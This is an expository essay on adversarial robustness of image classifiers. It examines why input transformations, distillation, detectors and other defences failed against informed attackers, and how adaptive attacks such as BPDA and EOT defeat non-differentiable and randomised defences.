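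*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) offers a useful term for what such tests leave open. A model's obscurity to an attack is the difference between its true worst-case risk and the risk measured with that attack. In terms of robust accuracy, with A₀ again for the attacks tried and A for all that the threat model permits, this is

$$R_{A_0}(D) - R_A(D).$$

The strongest transformations kept accuracy above 60% at the smallest perturbation size tested when the attacks were designed without knowledge of the defence. Within months, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reported in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that attacks designed for the transformations reduced accuracy to 0% at the same size. All of the accuracy measured earlier at that size had therefore depended on the attacker not knowing the defence.

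### Their reply: non-differentiable and random

Guo and colleagues did consider attackers who know the transformation. In their view, the critical question was whether an attacker can build the transformation into the attack. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, is probably a weak defence because gradients pass through it and all the usual attacks still work. A strong transformation should therefore be non-differentiable and random, and they gave reasons for thinking that their two best ones qualify:

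- Gradients do not pass easily through either one. Total variance minimization solves an optimisation problem that depends on random draws, and quilting makes a discrete choice of patches and then a graph cut.
- The attacker cannot predict the draw. A successful perturbation has to change the answer for the whole range of images that the transformation might produce, and this is harder than changing it for one image.

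This reply is much better than the experiments because it doesn't depend on keeping the method secret. Fresh randomness for each input is a legitimate secret, and non-differentiability plays a role similar to a hard mathematical problem in cryptography, which attackers know but can't solve quickly. If either obstacle had stopped attackers who knew the method, the defences would have satisfied Kerckhoffs's principle.

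But there was hardly any evidence that they would. None of the attackers tried to differentiate through a transformation, so non-differentiability cannot account for any of the measured accuracies. Randomness cannot account for the 80–90% result either, because quilting in that experiment always used the single closest patch (K = 1), which involves no random choice. Only later experiments chose among ten patches.

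Guo and colleagues inferred from the grey-box results that randomness is "particularly crucial", since the random transformations had beaten the deterministic ones. But the random ones also alter the image far more heavily than mild JPEG compression does, which alone might explain the difference. Separating the two explanations would require running quilting with K = 1 and K = 10 against the same grey-box attack, and the grey-box tests used only K = 10.

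Keeping the network accurate may also weaken the argument about randomness. Random draws that changed the network's answers would reduce its ordinary accuracy, so Guo and colleagues retrained it on transformed images to make its answers stable. The more stable the answers are, the less the differences between draws affect the network, and the more likely a perturbation that works for some draws is to work for most. Finding a perturbation that works across the whole distribution is still harder, but perhaps not by much.

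The patch database in the quilting defence might have served as a key, since a defender could hide it and easily sample another million patches. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* mentions, citing a private exchange with Guo and colleagues, that quilting may be stronger against an attacker who lacks complete information about the exact process. But an attacker can also sample a million patches, and patches from the same kind of photographs may well be similar enough for an attack to work. Guo and colleagues did not test this, and left attacks designed specifically against their transformations to future work.

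### Steps 2 to 4: limits are not secrets

Even if the transformations had withstood attack, the argument against model-specific defences would still be invalid. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes an attacker by knowledge of the system, constraints such as a perturbation budget, and computing effort. Kerckhoffs's principle concerns only knowledge, and neither of the assumptions that Guo and colleagues give as examples in step 2 is about knowledge.

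The norm constrains the attacker, so a designer who trains a network to withstand a certain L∞ budget can publish that number, and the attacker still has to find a perturbation within the budget that works. Carlini and colleagues say that critics must keep to the stated threat model. By that rule, an attacker who makes a large L2 change instead may have found an important limitation but has not broken the defence.

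The number of iterations concerns effort, and here Guo and colleagues have a point, because a real attacker can usually run more of them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* calls it "not meaningful" to limit an attacker artificially to fewer than several thousand iterations. (The transformations' own tests used I-FGSM with 10 iterations, DeepFool with 5 and Carlini-Wagner with 100.)

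Step 3 is therefore true but covers two different cases. An attacker who learns how a defence works may find a better attack within the threat model's stated limits, which refutes the defence, or may go outside those limits, which shows that the threat model was too narrow for the intended use. Under step 4, both count as violations of Kerckhoffs's principle, but only a defence that fails in the first way depended on secrecy.

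A narrower argument does hold: a model-specific defence violates Kerckhoffs's principle if it works only against the attack algorithm used in its training. Being model-specific is not enough to show that a defence has this flaw, so finding out requires attacking the defence.

### Step 5: independent of the model, dependent on the attacker

Step 5 has a different fault. A model-agnostic defence doesn't depend on which model it protects, but it may still depend on what the attacker knows. A transformation can work equally well in front of any network and still fail once an attacker knows about it.

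Guo and colleagues would answer that their transformations worked against four different attacks without training on any of them, which they credited to the defences being model-agnostic. This is an advantage over a defence fitted to one attack. But the four attacks differ mainly in how they search and which norm they use. The attacker knows the same things about the defence in all four, so success against them is not evidence that the defence would work against an informed attacker.

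The transformations also rest on assumptions about the perturbation. According to Guo and colleagues, total variance minimization works because adversarial perturbations "tend to be small and localized". Guo, the first author, soon showed how much depends on this kind of assumption. One can write any image as a sum of cosine waves, some slow (broad shapes) and some fast (fine texture). Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) restricted attacks to the slow waves in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, after checking that enough adversarial examples remain. On an undefended ResNet-50, the Carlini-Wagner attack still succeeded on every image when it could adjust only 2,352 numbers instead of 150,528, although the mean squared change was about 2.5 times as large.

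Guo, Frank and Weinberger then attacked JPEG compression at quality 75 and reduction to 3 bits, using the earlier paper's settings. The attacker could only submit images and see whether the system still gave the original label. They started from the boundary attack, which takes an image that the system already gets wrong and moves it gradually towards the original, keeping only the steps that leave it misclassified. In its usual form, this attack made no progress against either defence. When restricted to slow waves, it brought the average squared change down to about 0.001 after 30,000 queries, or a typical change of 0.03 per colour value. The attack used no knowledge of the exact transformation. Both defences relied on perturbations being fine-grained, so the attacker only had to make a coarser one. They did not try the attack on total variance minimization or quilting.

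Model-specific defences can share this assumption. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019), Sharma, Ding and Brubaker attacked adversarially trained ImageNet models and the winning defences from a 2017 competition. They found that low-frequency perturbations were more effective than unrestricted ones, and concluded that these defences' robustness relies on perturbations being high-frequency.

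### Two separate properties

Vaishnavi, Eykholt and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defenses using Adversarially Trained Autoencoders*, give a more exact definition of "model-agnostic". A fully model-agnostic defence has three properties:

- **Unintrusive:** it does not change the model's weights, its layers or the size of its input.
- **Transferable:** it can move from one trained model to another without modification and give similar robustness.
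- **Black-box compatible:** it needs no information about the model beyond its output.

These properties matter to people who use a model they cannot retrain, perhaps because the weights or training data are proprietary. Vaishnavi and colleagues cite a survey of 16,167 machine-learning projects on GitHub in 2016, which found that about 14% reused one of five popular models. For such users, a defence they can attach from outside is useful whether or not it involves secrecy.

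By this definition, the 2018 defences are only partly model-agnostic. The transformations don't change the model, but the results of 80–90% and up to 50% came from networks that Guo and colleagues had retrained on transformed images, and retraining is intrusive. Without retraining, quilting severely reduced accuracy on unaltered images.

Vaishnavi and colleagues compare six defences and list robustness to adaptive white-box attacks separately from the three properties. Adversarial training and a related method that extracts robust features are robust to these attacks but have none of the properties. Three defences that clean the input with a generative or denoising network have the properties, though one of them, Defense-GAN, is black-box compatible only on simple datasets. None of these three is robust to adaptive white-box attacks. The sixth defence, their own, has both the properties and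 the robustness to some degree.

Their method, AAA, puts an autoencoder, a network that reconstructs its input image, in front of the classifier. Vaishnavi and colleagues keep the classifier's weights fixed and train the autoencoder on adversarial examples that PGD computes through both networks together, so the attacker in training knows about the defence from the start. On CIFAR-10, one autoencoder protected three different classifiers, whose accuracy under PGD was between 42.9% and 45.3%. Adversarially training each classifier separately gave between 36.4% and 45.9%.

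Where a defence sits thus does not determine whether it survives disclosure, and defences exist for all four combinations of placement and outcome. A defence "survives" here if it keeps substantial robust accuracy against the strongest informed attack reported in the works cited.

| | Survives disclosure | Fails on disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| **Built into the model** | Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues: about 46% on CIFAR-10 | Thermometer encoding: from 50% to 0% on CIFAR-10 |
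| **Placed around the model** | AAA: about 43–45% on CIFAR-10 | The transformations of Guo and colleagues: from over 60% to 0% on ImageNet |

Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of binary digits, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000 with ten levels. It requires a network trained on these codes. Its designers' own attack reduced the network's accuracy to 50%, but Athalye, Carlini and Wagner adapted their attack to the encoding and reduced it to 0%. Defensive distillation belongs in the same category.

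If the 2018 argument were right, the top-left and bottom-right cells would be empty. The bottom-left cell has the weakest evidence of the four. Vaishnavi and colleagues tested AAA themselves, mainly with PGD, the attack they had trained it on, and they expected it to be weaker against other kinds of attack. Training it required the gradients of the classifiers it would protect. A version with an added reconstruction penalty protected a classifier not used in its training on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar benchmark of clothing images, but not on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy under PGD was 85.3% on MNIST and 49.7% on Fashion-MNIST.

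AAA also relies on an assumption about what the attacker can do, the kind criticised in step 2, even though the defence sits outside the model. Its autoencoder was trained to resist L∞ perturbations of a stated size, which was 8 brightness steps on CIFAR-10.

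## Defences that assume an attack type or a smooth model

The 2018 case against model-specific defences depends on the empirical claim that they fail once the attacker changes the attack. Guo and colleagues tested only one such defence, ensemble adversarial training. Other researchers have attacked many more, and the results depend more on what the designer assumed than on where the defence sits. Designers have made assumptions about the attacker's algorithm, the norm that limits the change to the input, the model's flatness around ordinary inputs, and the statistical properties of adversarial inputs.

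### The attack algorithm

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to the training set. Generating them with a single FGSM step takes the least computation. Ensemble adversarial training generates them using several already trained networks, so that the new network is trained on a wider variety of perturbations. The designer assumes that a network that resists many one-step perturbations will also resist those produced by other algorithms.

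Guo and colleagues attacked a published ImageNet network that its designers had trained on FGSM examples from two networks. They used an attack strength of 0.06, the same as for their own transformations.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 80.3% |
| FGSM | 69.15% |
| I-FGSM, 10 steps | 5.07% |
| DeepFool, 5 steps | 1.84% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2, 100 steps | 22.23% |

I-FGSM is FGSM repeated, and the repetition alone lowered the network's accuracy by another 64 percentage points. The attacker only had to use a different algorithm from the one used in training, and needed no insight into the defence. This is probably because a single step relies on a straight-line approximation of the loss at the original image. A network can do well in training if its loss curves sharply near each image, because the one long step then produces an image the network still classifies correctly. An attacker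 who recomputes the gradient after each short step can follow the curve.

The last two rows are harder to interpret. DeepFool differs from FGSM in both algorithm and norm (L2 rather than L∞), so its success can't be attributed to the algorithm alone. The 22% probably overstates the network's robustness. On an undefended ImageNet network, Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, run for 10,000 steps, needed about a third of the distortion that DeepFool needed (0.32 against 0.91).

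The comparison with the transformations was also uneven, because the attacker knew nothing about the transformations but had full access to this defence, which is the network itself. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), which introduced the method, claimed robustness mainly to black-box attacks, so the white-box figures don't refute its claim but do show how narrow it was.

A cleaner measurement of how much the number of steps matters comes from Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. One of the defences they examined combines several networks and trains them to disagree about the wrong answers. Its designers had reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 0.01, with ten steps for PGD and similar attacks. Tramèr and colleagues first changed only PGD's settings:

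| Change, added to the previous ones | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Step size three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |

They then used an attack that starts from a badly distorted image and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. Repeating it a few times reduced the accuracy to zero.

Guo and colleagues were therefore right about defences of this kind. But fixing them does not require moving the defence outside the model. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on many-step PGD examples, and it kept about half its accuracy under a longer attack.

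### The norm

A network trained against L∞ changes may fail against changes that are small in another norm. Sharma and Chen (2017) showed this with the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, whose training allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3. Sharma and Chen's attack dropped that limit and instead penalised a mixture of the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes) and the L2 norm. The resulting adversarial examples looked only slightly altered, although some pixels had changed a great deal.

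The claim of L∞ robustness covers small changes to every pixel, but not large changes to a few. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and changing all of them by 0.3 stays within the L∞ budget while giving an L2 distance of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4. On an undefended network, Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack needed to alter 16 pixels on average to obtain a chosen label. Even if all 16 go from black to white, the L2 distance is only 4, but the L∞ distance is 1, which is well over the budget.

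The L∞ budget of 0.3 also covers every perturbation with an L2 size of at most 0.3, because no single pixel can change by more than the L2 size of the whole perturbation. This guarantee is modest, since Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack needed perturbations with an average L2 size of 1.76 even on the undefended network.

Sharma and Chen's examples exceeded the stated budget of 0.3 per pixel, so they show a limit of the claim without refuting it.

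One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined failed against L0 attacks, the type it was meant to withstand. It compresses each image by keeping only its largest frequency components. Its designers claimed over 75% accuracy on MNIST when the attacker may change 55 pixels. That figure was suspicious, since changing 25 pixels can be enough to make people read a different digit. Tramèr and colleagues ran Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack through the compression and the classifier together. The attack changed a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 for an undefended network. It stayed within the threat model, so it refutes the claim.

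One response is to train against several norms at once, but increasing robustness to one type of perturbation can reduce robustness to another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved this for a simple statistical model. When they trained one MNIST network against L∞, L1 and L2 attacks together, it reached only about 50% robust accuracy. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, first released in 2019 and later expanded, goes beyond norms with eighteen new attacks, such as simulated snow. It finds that the usual robustness measures are poor predictors of how well a model withstands attacks absent from its training.

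### Smoothness at the data points

A model is smooth if a small change to the input can change the output only a little. A gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of a point, so a model can have a small gradient at every data point and still have an output that changes sharply a short distance away.

Defensive distillation made this mistake. The softmax function, which turns logits Z into probabilities, can include a constant T called the temperature:

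$$p_i = \frac{e^{Z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j/T}}.$$

The designer trains the network at a high temperature T and then uses it at T = 1. For two classes whose logits differ by g, the probability of the leading class at T = 1 is p = 1/(1 + e^(−g)), and p changes with g at a rate of p(1 − p).

Suppose ordinary training produces a gap of 5. Then p is 0.993 and p(1 − p) is about 0.007, which is small but usable. Training at T = 20 divides the gap by 20 before computing the probability, so the network must learn a gap of 100 to be equally confident. At T = 1 the gap is still 100, and p(1 − p) is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. A computer that uses 32-bit numbers rounds p to exactly 1 and gets zero for the product. In practice, Carlini and Wagner found that training at T = 100 raised the average total size of the logits from 5.8 to 482.

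Scaling the logits does not move the decision boundary, because a logit gap of zero stays zero. The attacker therefore has to change the image by as much as before. Suppose the original gap is 5 and the attacker can lower it by 0.5 for each 0.01 of L∞ change, so that closing it takes a change of 0.1. If distillation multiplies every logit by 20, the gap becomes 100, but each 0.01 of change now lowers it by 10, so closing it still takes 0.1.

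*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) reported that distillation shrinks the gradients that attackers use by a factor of 10³⁰, and gave this as the reason the defence works. This explanation was correct for the attacks tested in the paper. On one network, an attacker also had to modify about 800% more input features on average. Both results describe how existing attacks performed. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) reported that the defence also stops FGSM. But FGSM needs the sign of the gradient, so a vanishing gradient could stop it too.

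Carlini and Wagner first broke the defence in the same month by scaling the logits back down, which in this example brings the gap back from 100 to 5. In a fuller analysis in August, they restored the gradient another way, by skipping the softmax and computing the attack's loss from the logits, which do not saturate. Their L0, L2 and L∞ attacks all work this way, and each succeeded on distilled networks 100% of the time.

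The July paper includes a useful control. The modified attack that succeeded on 96.4% of images against the distilled network, changing 36 pixels on average, succeeded on only 86% against an ordinary network and needed 45 pixels. Distillation had not even made the attacker's work slightly harder. (Carlini and Wagner warn that the comparison is not quite fair, because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks.)

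The older attack faced another superficial obstacle besides the vanishing gradient. One version already worked from the logits but still failed, because it treated all changes in them as equally important. It would reject a pixel that raised the target's logit from 10 to 20 if the same pixel raised the other logits from a total of −100 to −80, although classes with such low logits have almost no effect on the outcome. Distillation made this flaw much worse by enlarging all the logits.

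*Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) concedes that attackers can evade the original method and proposes a variant. It also points to transfer attacks, in which the attacker uses another network's gradient and so doesn't need to repair the distilled network's.

Other designers tried to make the model smooth everywhere instead of only at the data points. Parseval networks (Cissé, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2017) keep each layer's weights close to a form that cannot stretch distances, so a small change to the input should not grow as it passes through the network. If the gap between the top two logits is g and can fall by at most K per unit of input change, an attacker has to change the input by at least g/K. Distillation multiplies both g and K by about T, so this minimum stays about the same. The Parseval idea is sounder because limiting K while keeping a decent gap raises the minimum.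 But a training penalty only encourages a small K, and a designer who wants a guarantee has to prove an upper bound on K. Guo and colleagues list Parseval networks among the model-specific defences that violate Kerckhoffs's principle, but they did not attack one.

### The statistics of adversarial inputs

If a classifier cannot resist adversarial examples, a separate test might still recognise and reject them. This requires adversarial inputs to differ from ordinary ones in some way that an attacker cannot remove. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detectors from seven papers. They used their own L2 attack and considered an attacker unaware of the detector, one fully informed about it, and one who knew the method but not the detector's weights or exact training data. They could not get the original code for seven of the detectors and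 wrote their own versions, which may have contributed to some of the detectors' failures.

Six of the ten defences did much worse than their designers had reported, even when the attacker did not know a defence was in use. One, which uses the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of adversarial examples from simple attacks. The best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of those from the stronger attack and falsely flagged 28% of ordinary images.

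Hendrycks and Gimpel tried to detect adversarial examples with principal component analysis, which rewrites each image as a mixture of patterns, ordered by how much the training images vary along them. Adversarial digits contained more of the last patterns. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the border of MNIST images, whose pixels make up most of those patterns. Each MNIST digit sits in the centre of a larger frame, so the border is almost always black in ordinary images, while attacks leave faint marks there. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10 photographs, which have no such border. Even on MNIST, Carlini and Wagner could avoid detection by restricting their changes to the earlier patterns.

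A fully informed attacker can attack the classifier and the detector as if they were one network. Suppose the classifier has logits Z₁ to Z_N, and the detector gives a score D that is positive for suspicious inputs. Carlini and Wagner added one more class, "adversarial", with the logit

$$G_{N+1} = (D + 1)\,\max_j Z_j.$$

If the highest ordinary logit is 10 and D is 0.5, the extra class has a logit of 15, so the combined network chooses it. If D is −0.5, the extra class has a logit of only 5, and the network chooses an ordinary class. Any attack that makes the combined network choose a wrong ordinary class has therefore fooled both the classifier and the detector. Against a detector of this type on MNIST, the attack succeeded every time, with an average L2 change of 2.31, compared with 2.05 for the undefended classifier.

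These detectors also failed when the attacker could not see their weights. Grosse and colleagues had retrained the classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples, and it detected 98.5% of attacks by someone unaware of the defence. Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, trained the defender's network on one half and their own copy on the other, and attacked the copy. The resulting examples fooled the defender's network 98% of the time. Their average change was 5.3, compared with 2.26 when the attacker had full access to the defended network, so hiding the weights more than doubled the change needed. When neither network had the detector, the attack also succeeded 98% of the time, with an average change of 5.1, so the detector increased the change needed by about 4%.

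The most successful of the ten detectors used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units in the network. It ran the network 30 times on each input and rejected the input if the answers varied too much. Carlini and Wagner first tried the combined-network attack, but the detector still caught 60% of the examples because the amount of variation can differ by several orders of magnitude between inputs, and no fixed weight balanced it against the rest of the loss. They then fixed a number of random draws and looked for one perturbation that gave the wanted label in all of them. This fooled the defence 98% of the time, but it required larger perturbations. The average size rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST, which people may begin to notice, and about fivefold on CIFAR-10, though the change there was still imperceptible. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only detector they had not completely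 broken.

Another of the ten defences leaves the model unchanged and blurs the image by averaging every 3 × 3 block of pixels. When the attacker was unaware of the blur, it stopped 80% of adversarial examples that barely crossed the decision boundary. But averaging is the same operation as an extra network layer, so an attacker who knows about it can include it in the gradient calculation. Attacks that did so needed no larger change to the image than attacks on the model without the blur.

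### What adapting consists of

A tester who stopped after the first attempt on the dropout detector would have reported that it caught 60% of attacks by a fully informed attacker. By 2020, stopping too early had become a common error. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defence papers that tested an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. They examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and lowered the accuracy or detection rate of all but one well below its designers' figures. The exception was a detector for altered speech recordings. They fooled it every time too, but needed a slightly larger change than for an undefended system (46 against 41 on a 16-bit scale).

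Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without checking whether it suited their own. Tramèr and colleagues read each paper and its code to work out why existing attacks failed, then wrote a loss that avoided the problem and ran the new attack. When it did worse than expected, they revised their explanation.

The loss that an attack maximises should rise only when the attack gets closer to success, which is hard to ensure. One defence scores an image with a separate detector for each class and chooses the class with the highest score. Its designers attacked it by raising the highest score among the wrong classes. But a perturbation that raises every score by the same amount also raises this loss without changing the answer, and an attack can use its whole perturbation budget that way.

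*The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019), one of the thirteen, shows the whole process. The defence detects adversarial examples by adding random noise to the input and measuring how much, on average, the predicted class's logit lead over each other class shrinks. It rejects the input if the shrinkage exceeds a threshold for any of those classes. The designers assumed that noise disturbs adversarial examples more than ordinary images. They reported that the defence caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8 brightness steps.

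The shrinkage is the lead before the noise minus the average lead after it. Tramèr and colleagues considered these two terms separately. An input is suspicious if its lead before the noise is unusually high or its average lead afterwards is unusually low. Some invented figures, with a threshold of 6, show how different attacks can be detected.

| Input | Lead before noise | Average lead after noise | Shrinkage |
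|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Carlini-Wagner example, just across the boundary | 0 | −8 | 8 |
| PGD example | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| PGD example made to withstand noise | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Example with the logits of an ordinary image | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| The same, made to withstand noise | 10 | 8 | 2 |

The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that works, so its examples sit close to the decision boundary and noise pushes them back over it. PGD maximises the loss, which produces an extremely confident wrong answer, and noise then lowers that confidence. The designers had tried an adaptive attack, PGD with gradients averaged over many noise draws. The resulting wrong answer persists under noise, but PGD still raises the wrong class's lead over the other classes far above its normal level.

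An attacker thus needs an example that is as confident as an ordinary image and no more. Tramèr and colleagues picked an ordinary image x_t from another class and used PGD to find a perturbed image x' that minimises

$$\| z(x') - z(x_t) \|_2^2,$$

where z gives the logits. The classifier now produces nearly the same logits for the altered photograph of a cat, say, as for a real photograph of a truck. This fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught 17% of the examples. A more elaborate version of the detector, which used ten types of noise and had to run the network thousands of times per image, caught only 10%, because testing more types of noise forced its designers to loosen the thresholds to avoid false alarms. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the same objective over the noise draws, detection fell to 0%, less than the rate of false alarms on ordinary images. Averaging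 over the noise had failed for the designers because they had combined it with the wrong objective.

They also caution that imitating another image's logits is hard on an adversarially trained network, so this attack would probably fail if the detector protected such a network. They leave open how well the detector and adversarial training together would resist an attack designed for the combination.

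Other defences called for other changes. All the figures below are for CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8 brightness steps.

| Defence | Why the earlier attack fell short | Change to the attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | The output jumps, so a gradient is valid only very close to the point | Average the gradient over 20,000 random nearby points | 50.0% | 0.16% |
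| Max-Mahalanobis loss | The top logit is near 0 and the others near −200 | Move the network's features directly towards those of another class | 24% | under 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes | The last step of the calculation is numerically unstable | Remove that step, change the loss and try every wrong class in turn | 57% | under 5% |
| Mixup inference | It averaged finished perturbations from weak attacks | Include the random mixing in each gradient calculation | about 57% | 43.9% |
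| Asymmetrical adversarial training | The loss could rise without changing the answer | Try every wrong class in turn with a suitable loss | 55% | 37% |

The Max-Mahalanobis defence shows why earlier attacks are poor templates for new ones. Its logits reminded Tramèr and colleagues of defensive distillation, so they divided the logits by a constant, which had worked against that defence. Accuracy fell only from 24% to 18%. The network classifies an image by finding which of several fixed target vectors is closest to the image's features, and the attack worked properly only once its loss measured that distance.

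For the same reason, Tramèr and colleagues doubt that anyone can automate the work. AutoAttack, a standard package of strong attacks, had already been run on four of the thirteen defences. In two of those cases it only partly succeeded, while Tramèr and colleagues broke the defence completely. They suggest as an informal rule that for any given attack, someone can build a non-robust defence that stops it.

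The thirteen defences were chosen to illustrate different ideas, so the fact that all thirteen failed does not give a failure rate for the whole field. It is still strong evidence, especially as the designers of twelve of them replied and confirmed the results. Some defences kept some accuracy under attack. Mixup inference kept 43.9%, but the adversarially trained network underneath it scored 42.5% without mixing. Asymmetrical adversarial training kept 37%, less than ordinary adversarial training achieves. Adding k-Winners-Take-All to adversarial training removed nearly all the robustness that the training would have given by itself, probably because the attack used during training could not find real adversarial examples. ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, is the one partial exception, because it kept about 15% without adversarial training. Its classifier alone,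 trained only on reconstructed images, stayed at or above 10%.

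## How informed attackers get past non-differentiable and random defences

Guo and colleagues expected non-differentiability and randomness to protect a transformation even from attackers who know it, but they did not test this. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested it in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, where they also attacked eight other defences from ICLR 2018. Their attacker knows the network's weights, how the defence works and the probability of every random draw, but not the draws themselves, which Kerckhoffs's principle allows a defender to keep secret.

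### Three kinds of obfuscated gradients

A gradient attack can fail because no adversarial example exists within the budget, or because the gradient does not lead to the ones that do exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner call gradients obfuscated when a defence's design makes them useless to an attacker, and they describe three kinds of obfuscated gradients.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. Rounding causes them because the output stays constant as a pixel changes and then jumps. An unstable calculation can also cause them, even if every step is differentiable.

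Stochastic gradients change from run to run because the defence uses random numbers. A gradient computed for one draw of these numbers may point the wrong way for the next.

Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long calculations, such as an optimisation loop that a defence runs on each image before classifying it. Each step multiplies the gradient by some factor. Over 100 steps, halving the gradient each time shrinks it to about 10⁻³⁰ of its original size, and doubling it each time makes it about 10³⁰ times larger, so it is unusable in both cases.

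Testers can often recognise the problem without knowing its cause, because a failing attack produces results that make no sense for a working one.

| Result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat many-step attacks | More steps should help, so the longer attack is probably stuck |
| Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks | The white-box attacker knows everything the black-box attacker knows |
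| An attack with no budget limit succeeds less than 100% of the time | Without a limit, the attacker could replace the whole image |
| Trying 100,000 or more random changes finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed | A useful gradient is a far better guide than chance |
| A much larger budget does not increase success | The attacker has many more changes to choose from |

Some designers had published such results themselves. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy under its designers' white-box attack but only 67% on adversarial examples transferred from another network. Defense-GAN replaces each image with the closest one a generative network can produce. In its designers' tests, the Carlini-Wagner attack could change images without limit, yet it fooled the weakest version of the defence only 30% of the time and the strongest less than 5%.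 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner warn that these signs may not reveal every case.

### BPDA: replacing the gradient

Suppose the system cleans an image with g and classifies the result with f. By the chain rule, the gradient of the whole system is

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) = J_g(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u=g(x)},$$

where the matrix J_g gives the rate at which each output pixel of g changes with each input pixel. The second factor is the ordinary gradient of the classifier, computed at the cleaned image. Only J_g is a problem when g is non-differentiable.

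But a transformation that cleans an image usually leaves it looking much the same, or the classifier would no longer recognise it. So g(x) ≈ x, and g behaves roughly like the function that returns its input unchanged, whose matrix is the identity. Using that in place of J_g gives

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u=g(x)}.$$

In the simplest form of Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), the attacker runs the real defence on the current image, computes the classifier's gradient at the defence's output, and uses that gradient to adjust the current image.

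In a two-pixel example, the defence g rounds each pixel to the nearest 0.1. The classifier computes the score 2g₁ − g₂ − 0.4 from the rounded values and is right as long as the score is positive. At x = (0.50, 0.50) the score is 0.1. The true gradient is zero because a tiny change to either pixel doesn't change its rounded value, so an ordinary gradient attack leaves the image unchanged. An attacker who treats g as the identity when computing the gradient gets (2, −1) instead, and lowers the first pixel and raises the second to reduce the score.

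| Change per pixel | Image | After rounding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.1 |
| 0.04 | (0.46, 0.54) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.1 |
| 0.06 | (0.44, 0.56) | (0.4, 0.6) | −0.2 |

A change of 0.04 achieves nothing, but the stand-in gradient is still (2, −1), so the attacker keeps going and succeeds at 0.06.

The example also shows why the attacker must run the real defence forwards. An attacker who ignored the rounding would compute a score of −0.02 at a change of 0.04 and stop, although the real system still answers correctly. In experiments by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, using the stand-in in both directions was many times less effective against thermometer encoding than using it only backwards. It failed completely against PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to move each image towards a more probable one.

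With BPDA, the attacker can replace any troublesome part of a network with any differentiable function that resembles it, not just the identity, when computing gradients. For example, each digit of a thermometer code jumps from 0 to 1 when the pixel passes a certain level, so the attacker replaces it with a ramp that stays at 0 up to that level and then rises with the pixel. (The paper recovers the code by rounding the ramp down, but it should be rounded up.) Because each gradient is slightly wrong, BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack.

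### EOT: averaging over the draws

Randomness requires a different remedy. Let the defence draw a transformation t from a known distribution T. The attacker can't know which t the system will draw, but can try to lower the average score over all of them. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, \nabla_x f(t(x)) \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

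In Expectation over Transformation (EOT), the attacker draws k transformations at each step from the same distribution the defence uses, computes a gradient for each and follows their mean.

Suppose there are two equally likely transformations, A and B. The score is 0.05 under each, and its gradient is (2, −1) under A and (−1, 3) under B, so the mean gradient is (0.5, 1). The attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.1.

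| Attack | Change | Score under A | Score under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Against A only | (−0.1, +0.1) | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| Along the mean gradient | (−0.1, −0.1) | −0.05 | −0.15 |

A perturbation computed against A alone succeeds only when the system draws A. One that follows the mean gradient lowers the score less under A but makes it negative under both transformations, so it succeeds even if the system keeps its draw secret.

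When a transformation is both random and non-differentiable, the attacker computes BPDA gradients for many random draws of the transformation and averages them.

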